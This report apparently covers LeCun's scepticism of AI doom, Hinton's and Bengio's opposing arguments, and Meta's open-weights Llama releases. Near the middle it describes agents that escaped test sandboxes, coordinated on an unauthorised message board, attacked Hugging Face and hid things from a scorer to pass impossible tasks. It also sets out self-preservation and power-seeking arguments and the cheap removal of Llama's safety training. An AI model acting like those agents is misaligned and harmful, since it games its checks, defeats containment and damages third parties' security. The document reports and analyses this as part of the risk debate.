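# The Guardian's coverage of Yann LeCun, Meta and scepticism of AI doom

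## The three scientists, Meta and the newspaper

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped invent the technology behind modern artificial intelligence (AI) and who rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, until the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's most prestigious prize with LeCun, think the danger is real and have warned of it publicly since 2023. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, was one of the outlets that reported this disagreement to general readers. It also explained Meta's related decision in 2023 to start releasing its Llama models for others to download and run.

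Llama is a family of large language models, which are systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on models of this kind. In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs would count. "AI doom" is an informal name, often used by critics, for the view that advanced AI may well cause such a catastrophe. A person can think existential risk is worth studying without holding that view, because they may put the odds low.

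### A shared prize and a nickname

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gave its 2018 Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep neural networks. In its announcement, ACM (2019) described a neural network as layers of simple simulated units, called neurons, that influence one another through weighted connections. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. A learning algorithm works through examples, such as photographs labelled "cat", and adjusts the weights until they capture the relevant patterns, without anyone writing out rules for the task. The weights store what the network has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the working system.

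All three had backed neural networks when the idea was unfashionable. According to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM, Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had convinced much of the field that neural networks were nonsense. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what backpropagation could do. The method measures the error in a network's output and passes it back through the layers to correct the weights. Neural networks were not generally accepted until 2012, when Hinton and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent image-recognition contest. Hinton later became a vice-president at Google.

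LeCun came across Hinton's papers as a student and did a postdoctoral fellowship in Hinton's Toronto laboratory before joining Bell Labs in 1988. LeCun developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs. These networks look for the same small features all over an image. Banks used the resulting system to read handwritten cheques. Smith (2025) reports in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that it read 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States at one point. LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. In December 2013 he joined Facebook to found its research laboratory, FAIR, and in 2018 he gave up running it to become chief AI scientist.

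Bengio worked alongside LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, then built his career at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the research institute Mila. Today's language models build on his 2000 paper on representing words as patterns of numbers and on his group's later work on "attention", which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Bengio has advised Microsoft, but O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that he is the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant.

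The nickname "godfathers of AI" followed the Turing Award. ACM headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", and within a week Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, celebrated the "Godfathers of Deep Learning". The University of Toronto reported that Hinton told the Daily Telegraph he felt "slightly embarrassed" by the title. The label is useful to journalists because it quickly tells readers why these people deserve a hearing, but it also suggests that the three speak with equal authority on any question about AI. The award recognised them for making neural networks work, which only partly qualifies them to predict what the networks will do to society.

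When they won, little in their public remarks suggested that they would later split. Speaking to the ACM's magazine in 2019, Bengio said that human-level AI "might take a very long time", and LeCun said that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. Hinton worried about autonomous weapons and LeCun about governments using AI to track people, but extinction did not come up. But that same year LeCun co-wrote an article for Scientific American arguing that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

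### The parting in 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, changed the minds of two of the three scientists. Bengio has said that he first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some, but grew more and more impressed over the next month or two. Before that, he wrote, it had "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. On 29 March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

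Bengio's main reasons at that point, set out in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, were disinformation, the concentration of power and companies cutting corners under competition. He wrote that he was "not aligned" with much of what others had written about existential risk. Two months later he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed it. A report that has Bengio simply "calling for caution" in 2023 could therefore describe either of two rather different positions, depending on its date.

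Hinton's change was more abrupt. On 1 May 2023 he announced that he had left Google "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without weighing the effect on the company, as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Two days later he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us", and that he was not sure there was a solution. Bengio told the Associated Press the same day that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, with Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist. Hinton later told a University of Edinburgh interviewer that he had wanted people to understand that there "really was an existential threat, even though it's longer term".

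LeCun stayed at Meta and opposed the proposed pause. In April 2023 he and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, held an online discussion against it. VentureBeat reported that LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and said governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He said that bias and the concentration of power were "real issues", and that making AI systems controllable and factual needed work. But he dismissed the scenario in which someone switches on a superhuman machine and it eliminates humanity, mainly because he sees no reason why intelligence should bring with it a wish to dominate.

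The shared nickname could obscure LeCun's disagreement with the other two scientists. Fortune (2023) opened a report at the end of May by saying that the three godfathers were now warning the industry to slow down. Much further down, it described LeCun as "far less worried" and quoted his rejection of any delay. Anyone who read only the first few paragraphs would have thought he held the opposite view.

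### LeCun after Meta

LeCun broke with Meta over technology and management, and existential risk played no visible part. Meta's Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations. In June the company invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had long argued that large language models would never reason and plan as people do, now reported to Wang. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun told the Financial Times that such models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" and that plenty of people at Meta would prefer him not to say so.

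On 19 November 2025 LeCun told colleagues in a memo that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, as Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported. He confirmed it the same day in a Facebook post that Channels TV (2025) quoted. LeCun is executive chairman of the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which is based in Paris. Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology firm Nabla, runs it. Smith (2025) wrote in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that Meta planned to partner with the company but not invest in it. In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

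AMI Labs works on world models, which are internal models of how the world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explained that such a model takes the state of the world at one moment and an imagined action, and predicts the state at the next moment. A machine with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead to the goal it has been given. A household robot, for instance, could work out, without trying it, that a plate left half over the edge of a table will fall.

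The hard part is learning the model. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun proposes a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One part of the system, the encoder, reduces the input to an abstract summary, and a second part predicts the next summary rather than the full picture. Training the two together should teach the encoder to keep whatever helps prediction and drop the rest. LeCun compares this to the gas law in physics, which relates pressure to temperature and volume and ignores the positions of individual molecules. A known problem, which researchers call collapse, is that the encoder can learn to produce the same summary for every input, which makes the predictions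 perfect but useless.

LeCun expected early versions within about a year and full-scale systems a few years after that. Fortune (2026) reported that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded another company, World Labs, on a related idea. LeCun told Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about which kind of machine will do so and what will happen then.

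LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger itself. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini asked about a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. LeCun blamed the people who had built "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable".

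While LeCun was at Meta, there was a suspicion that his statements served his employer's interests. That interview is evidence against the suspicion, though not conclusive, because his view did not soften after he left. He now has a stake in a company whose value depends on large language models turning out to be the wrong approach. This gives him a reason to call the models limited, but much less reason to call AI safe. Reporting that treats "language models are a dead end" and "AI will not kill us" as a single opinion conflates two claims, either of which could easily be true without the other.

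### What Meta gave away

A company that offers a chatbot runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse users' requests, keep records of them or close accounts. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Someone who downloads the weights of a Llama model can, for example, train it further at home on their own examples until it answers questions that Meta had trained it to refuse. Chatbot users cannot retrain a model this way by typing requests, and Meta cannot undo changes made to a downloaded copy.

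Open source is a stricter standard, which also covers the freedoms a licence grants and information about how the developer trained the model. Meta uses the term more loosely, and so did LeCun, its chief scientist. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued for the "open sourcing" of AI before the US Senate's intelligence committee, while allowing that not every model can or should be released that way. But he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama was released. He therefore spoke about the Llama releases much more as an advocate of the company's policy than as the engineer behind its products, a distinction obscured by the phrase "Meta's AI chief".

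### The Guardian

The Guardian is a centre-left daily, founded in Manchester in 1821 and now based in London, with a large online readership outside Britain. It publishes both news reports and opinion columns, which are different kinds of evidence. In a news report, the paper's own judgement shows in whom the reporter quotes, in what order, and under what headline. A columnist argues a case in their own name. A column that mocks or predicts AI doom shows that the editors thought the argument worth printing, but very little about how the newsroom covers LeCun. Counting reports and columns together will make the paper look more opinionated or more confused than its reporting is.

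This report was written without access to the Guardian's articles. Its claims about the coverage rest on studies of the press, other outlets' reports, and primary documents such as testimony and the scientists' own writing. It describes what the paper printed only where one of these sources documents it.

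## LeCun's case against AI doom, and the replies of Hinton and Bengio

LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea of AI doom since 2023. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to endanger people, he called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive", partly because he thinks they depress some high-school students.

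In the headline of its interview of 1 October 2026, Fortune reported that LeCun feels "zero concerns" about human extinction. In Forlini's text, the phrase refers to the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and LeCun dismisses extinction in a separate answer. Constantin (2026) also kept the two answers separate in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. The headline represents LeCun's view of extinction accurately, but it omits his more contestable opinion that AI agents breaking into another company's computers is no cause for concern.

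Even in Paris, LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He argues that they would be safe because intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and because engineers can make AI safe as they build it, as they did with aircraft. He also argues that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, so engineers have time to do this, and that alarm about AI serves companies that want rules to shut out their rivals.

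### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun said in Paris that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from later in 2023, he argued that the desire to dominate evolved in social species that live in hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, and they have no urge to dominate others. Even among humans, he said, the most intelligent are mostly not the ones who want to lead. He thought Hinton was wrong to assume that a more intelligent entity will "want to take over the world".

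Hinton's argument, as he now puts it, does not depend on any such desire. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that in September 2026 he gave the Atlantic the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own sake. Hinton therefore accepts that more intelligence can make a machine safer, but he worries about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself to reach the goal it has been given. Control over people and resources helps with almost any large task, so a much smarter machine would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

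LeCun's orangutan example is a weak answer to this argument, because an orangutan wants only food and somewhere to sleep and hasn't been given a task like fixing the atmosphere. His point does refute the cruder argument, which some people make, that a clever machine must be power-hungry.

Bengio's version concerns self-preservation. A machine cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Goldman (2026) described self-preservation and deception as the main reasons for Bengio's alarm over the past several years. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten extinction within ten years. The argument also applies to another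 of LeCun's Paris remarks, that AI will always run in a data centre "with an off switch", because the switch protects people only while the machine lacks either a reason or the means to stop them from using it.

Bengio has also grown more hopeful. He told Goldman in January 2026 that his new research had shifted his outlook "by a big margin". His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own, and so would have no reason to preserve itself. The January optimism is consistent with the May warning, because a safer design only helps if the companies racing to build agents adopt it.

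### Hinton's 10% to 20%

Hinton also argues from precedent. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December 2024, he said he knew of only one good example in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one: a baby controlling its mother. He added that even there the gap in intelligence is small, and that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen".

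The example suggests that a weaker party rarely controls a stronger one, but that it can when something has shaped the stronger party to care about the weaker one. LeCun could fairly add that every precedent in nature comes from evolution, and that engineers are free to build something different. Hinton said that people who promise it will all be fine are crazy, and so are people who say a takeover is inevitable.

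Later that month, Hinton said on BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. NDTV presented this as an increase on his earlier 10%, but Hinton was more hesitant in the exchange it quoted. Asked whether his view had changed, he said "Not really, 10% to 20%", and when the interviewer suggested that the odds had gone up, he replied "If anything."

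Hinton did not derive the figure from a model or data, and he has more or less said so. In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities". He contrasted LeCun, who he said thinks people will always stay in control because they will build machines to be obedient, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is confident that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hinton called both positions extreme.

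Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate in September 2026 as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. He said that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that the number is not based on a calculation. But the bus argument works just as well at 5% or 2%, so a critic who wants to answer it needs a positive reason to think the risk is close to zero.

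### Turbojets and guardrails

LeCun argues against AI doom by comparing AI to aircraft engineering. In Paris, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe today is like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He told TIME that airliners became reliable through decades of fine-tuning, and that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he went further, saying that developing AI with proper standards is safer than building jets, and that because progress comes gradually in many fields, no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers the Seoul remarks.

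In an editor's note on the aircraft comparison, TIME pointed out that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Hinton disagrees with LeCun most sharply on this point. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian. Engineers could learn from air crashes because plenty of them were still alive to study each one. LeCun could reply that developers will find the faults while AI systems are still weak. That works if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

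LeCun also proposes a design in which developers would hard-wire objectives so that the system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others have claimed. The planning machines he wants to build would discard any action whose predicted result broke a rule.

In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton rejected the idea that people will stay in control of AI because they make it. He said that nobody programs what a neural network learns, so getting it to behave is more like raising a child, with rewards, punishments and above all good examples.

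Hinton and LeCun are to some extent talking about different machines. Hinton's description fits the language models that companies sell now, and it gives good reason to doubt that anyone can simply build obedience into them. LeCun's guardrails are meant for a kind of system that does not yet exist at anything like human level. He conceded to TIME that safety is a problem "we haven't even begun to solve", because there is no good design for a superintelligent system to work on. If someone builds one, its guardrails will be only as good as its predictions, since it cannot reject a harmful action that it wrongly predicts will be harmless. LeCun's line of research is promising, but the results so far fall well short of justifying his confidence that it will succeed.

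### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides have offered an explanation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes it a useful test of their arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws, and hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face. LeCun blames the leaky test environments, or sandboxes. He told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

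The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

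The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded instead that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and that they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading and said these tools were often unreliable, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

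LeCun's explanation covers how the agents got out. The isolation plainly failed, although METR did not judge the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this question was outside the agreed scope. Leaky sandboxes cannot explain why hundreds of agents tried to get through the gaps. It is also hard to say that the agents were doing "exactly" what they had been asked when they themselves recognised that they were not. LeCun's remark is true only in the sense that they were trying to pass a test, as they had been asked to do.

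In that sense, though, the incident looks a lot like Hinton's argument about subgoals. To get a passing score, the agents tried to understand the scorer, and to do that they broke into a company. They acted without any wish to dominate, which supports what LeCun says about intelligence, but they still did serious damage to someone else's security.

Hinton overstated the deception in the incident when he said, as Ma reported, that the agents had conspired to deceive human researchers. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly tried to conceal things from the scorer. The agents did not prioritise their own survival either, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This is consistent with Bengio's argument, since he predicts self-preservation only when continuing to run serves the goal, but the incident is not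 evidence for his argument.

LeCun says the attack was "totally preventable", and better containment might well have stopped it. But in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, and Ma noted that some had happened after the company added safeguards in response to the July attack. LeCun is talking about what competent engineers could do, while Hinton and Bengio worry about how companies actually behave in a race. They may be closer on the practical remedy than they sound. According to Constantin, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists on 13 October 2026 in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models able to hack, and keep a record of failures. LeCun has every reason to want that too, since he blames badly built sandboxes.

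### Language models as an off-ramp

If machines as capable as people are a long way off, there is more time to get containment right. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that he was surprised by how well language models worked, but he called them "an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He said that making them bigger and training them on more data would not produce human intelligence. In October 2024, according to TechSpot, he said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

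LeCun makes one claim about what language models can do now and another about what they can ever do. The first has held up poorly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran joint projects over several days. According to METR, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. This is planning by any ordinary standard, and the agents used the message board as shared memory.

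LeCun has narrowed the claim himself. In Seoul he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge humans have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, especially software, because AI is itself software. There may be others. Ma mentions Anthropic's announcement that its AI model Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

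The claim that language models can never reach human-level intelligence is harder to test, because no list of successes can prove that a method has no ceiling. LeCun still held this view in April 2026, when he said that the industry's bet on language models reaching human level was "complete BS" and that current systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack took place entirely in software, so it does not test his claim about the physical world. He may be right that language models have a ceiling, but several abilities that he said they lacked in 2024 had appeared in systems built on them by 2026, which should lower confidence in where he puts it.

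The claim does less to rule out catastrophe than LeCun's tone suggests. A system does not have to match people at everything to do great harm. LeCun made a similar point at Brown, where he said that agents unable to predict the consequences of their actions "might be dangerous". He also expects other kinds of machine to reach human level eventually. He told the audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. Hinton guessed in December 2024 that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within roughly 4 to 19 years. Those forecasts can both be true. Even if LeCun is right about language models, people will still need a reliable way to control machines smarter than themselves, though perhaps later.

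### Whom the alarm serves

LeCun's remaining claim is about motives. Regulatory capture occurs when firms benefit themselves by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. In late 2023 Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. LeCun was more careful in a post quoted by VentureBeat. He said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, but that they were wrong, exaggerated it, and had a superiority complex that led them to think only they should build such systems. He also praised Meta for releasing its models openly and "not lying" about the danger.

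This is a reasonable warning about companies, since a licensing regime costs a rich laboratory much less than it costs a start-up and could stop a developer from giving a model away. But it doesn't explain Hinton and Bengio well. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak out, and Bengio never took a job with a technology giant. Their proposals would also cost the big laboratories money. In October 2023 they and 22 other experts asked companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. When leading laboratories backed calls to slow down in 2026, Hinton told the Atlantic that this was better than nothing but not good enough, and that governments needed independent evaluators to test the models.

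LeCun's motives are open to suspicion too, though nobody's motives are evidence of whether the risk is real. He admitted to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent", and Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding rules on open models.

By October 2026 LeCun was making a different accusation. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded", and said that when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman talk about AI killing everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that Hinton, by contrast, is pleased that Anthropic gives warnings about AI.

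The newer accusation is hard to reconcile with the older one, because deluded people believe what they say. Frightening the public and damaging the whole industry is also a strange way to win an advantage. LeCun could still argue that sincere fear leads to bad rules that happen to favour the biggest companies. That would be an objection to particular regulations, and someone could accept all of it and still think Hinton and Bengio are right about the dangers of AI.

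## Meta's release of Llama and the dispute over open weights

Rules against open models would have hit Meta harder than most companies, because by the end of 2023 it was giving its best language models away. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced four versions with 7 to 65 billion parameters. More parameters generally make a model more capable and more expensive to run. Meta was more cautious with this first release: the licence ruled out commercial use, and the company vetted applicants case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

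The vetting failed almost immediately. Someone leaked the model online, and Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023). Takedown requests can remove a file from a website but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

### Llama 2 and the "quite stupid" defence

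On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). Meta had tried to choose who could use the first version, and reported that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for it. The Llama 2 licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve rival language models.

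In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They had also trained one with 34 billion but held it back because they had not had time to "sufficiently red team" it, or deliberately attack it to find unsafe behaviour. So Meta's own researchers thought a model could be released too early. They published each model in a chat version trained to refuse dangerous requests and a raw version without that training. They told users of the raw version to be "particularly cautious".

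LeCun has said that Meta debated the release at length internally before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to go ahead. Zuckerberg gave some of the commercial reasons in a public letter a year later. He wrote that Meta does not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and that it does not want to depend on a competitor's technology. These reasons do not make the safety argument wrong, but they mean Meta would probably have wanted to release Llama 2 even if that argument had been somewhat weaker.

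Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the decision on BBC radio that July. He said that warnings about AI as a threat to humanity concerned systems that did not yet exist, and that models like Llama 2 were "quite stupid". This was a fair description of Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest Llama 2 model scored 29.9% on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, against 67% for GPT-4.

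Clegg's defence only covers stupid models. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) put its HumanEval score at 89%, just behind the 90.2% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The comparison with Llama 2 is rough, since the older score is for a version without chat training, but the new model was clearly better. Meta had used almost 50 times as much computation to train it as it had used for the largest Llama 2. Defending this release required a different argument, and Meta mostly relied on the claim that openness itself makes AI safer.

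### Why Llama is not open source

With Llama 3.1, Meta relaxed one of its terms. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced that developers could now use the outputs to improve other models. The rest of the licence, which Meta published with the weights, remained restrictive:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date still had to ask permission, which Meta could refuse as it liked.
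- Anyone distributing a product built on the model had to display "Built with Llama", and any new model improved with its outputs had to have a name starting with "Llama".
- An attached policy banned a long list of uses, including military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure.

Llama 4 also came with a geographical limit. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, which have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters but each use only 17 billion at a time. It also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it, saying it was still in training. Scout and Maverick are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, people living in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to the multimodal models, though they may use other companies' products that contain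 them. Meta says that someone who lives in the EU but works for a company based outside it may use such a model at work but not for their own purposes.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must also publish their code, the parameters and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

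Llama does not meet the open-source requirement of freedom to use, because Meta discriminates by company size, purpose and, with Llama 4, the user's address. It also fails the requirement on data, because nobody could build an equivalent from Touvron and colleagues' description of Llama 2's training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". In an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor accused Meta of "open washing".

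Whether Llama is called "open source" affects the safety argument, because much of the trust people place in open-source software comes from outsiders being able to inspect how it works. Outsiders can test Llama as much as they like, but they cannot check what went into it. The licence limits do little for safety, because someone planning a crime with the model will not worry about breaching Meta's terms.

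### What open weights are good for

The best argument for open weights is that they let outsiders find a model's flaws. Researchers can download the model and run experiments that a company would never allow on its own servers, such as studying its internal workings. They can also repeat those experiments years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company that sells access to a chatbot can change or withdraw it overnight. When it launched Llama 2, Meta argued that thousands of developers would "stress test" the model and find and fix problems faster.

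Outside researchers who find a flaw in an open model may not be able to fix it, however. Zuckerberg made the comparison with software in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can spot their flaws. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can usually point to the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters that way. Researchers may discover that a model gives dangerous answers without being able to say why, and releasing a corrected version leaves copies of the old one in circulation.

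Open weights also spread the benefits of AI more widely. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a start-up can build on a model it could not afford to train. Touvron and colleagues hoped the release of Llama 2 would create "a more level playing field" for small businesses.

Zuckerberg takes this much further. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he thinks everyone's systems would be harder to break into if everyone had a powerful AI for computer security. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

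The worry about concentrated power is serious, and people who fear AI catastrophe often share it. But open weights distribute the model without distributing the computers needed to run it. Meta admitted that Llama 3.1's largest version would be "challenging" for the average developer to use. A government or a large company can run thousands of copies of a model when a hobbyist can barely run one. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he says that defenders will be safe because they have more computing power than criminals. His argument requires power to be spread widely enough to prevent tyranny but not so widely that attackers can match defenders, and he gives little reason to expect open release to achieve both.

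### What nobody can take back

Critics of open weights point out that a release is permanent. A company that discovers its chatbot helps people make a poison can change the chatbot that afternoon. If it has published the weights, it can only release a safer version, and people with bad intentions can keep using the old one.

Retraining a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests costs very little. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* that they could remove the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while leaving its abilities intact. Their work also illustrates the case for openness, since they could do it and warn others only because Meta had published the weights.

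Misuse is also hard to trace, because the developer has no records of what people do with a downloaded copy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta correctly replied that its policy forbade this. Criminals do not usually publish their work, but these researchers had described theirs in an academic paper, which is how the story came out.

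Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison is exaggerated for any Llama model, but the point behind it is reasonable. Training a leading model is too expensive for most people. Once the developer has published the weights, however, anyone can adapt the model cheaply, including a terrorist group that could never have trained it.

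Bengio has supported open-source software for most of his career, and in a July 2024 essay answering critics of AI safety he accepted that open release has real benefits at present. He objects to extending the policy automatically to much more capable systems, and to leaving that decision to the companies that build them. LeCun also accepts some limits, and told the Senate that not every model can or should be open. They differ mainly over how soon a model will be too dangerous to release, and each man's answer depends heavily on his view of existential risk.

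### The test of marginal risk

Most researchers now ask about the marginal risk of releasing an open model, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, such as search engines, closed chatbots or older open models. They do so because a dangerous answer from an open model might also be in a library book, so the answer alone does not show that releasing the model was a mistake.

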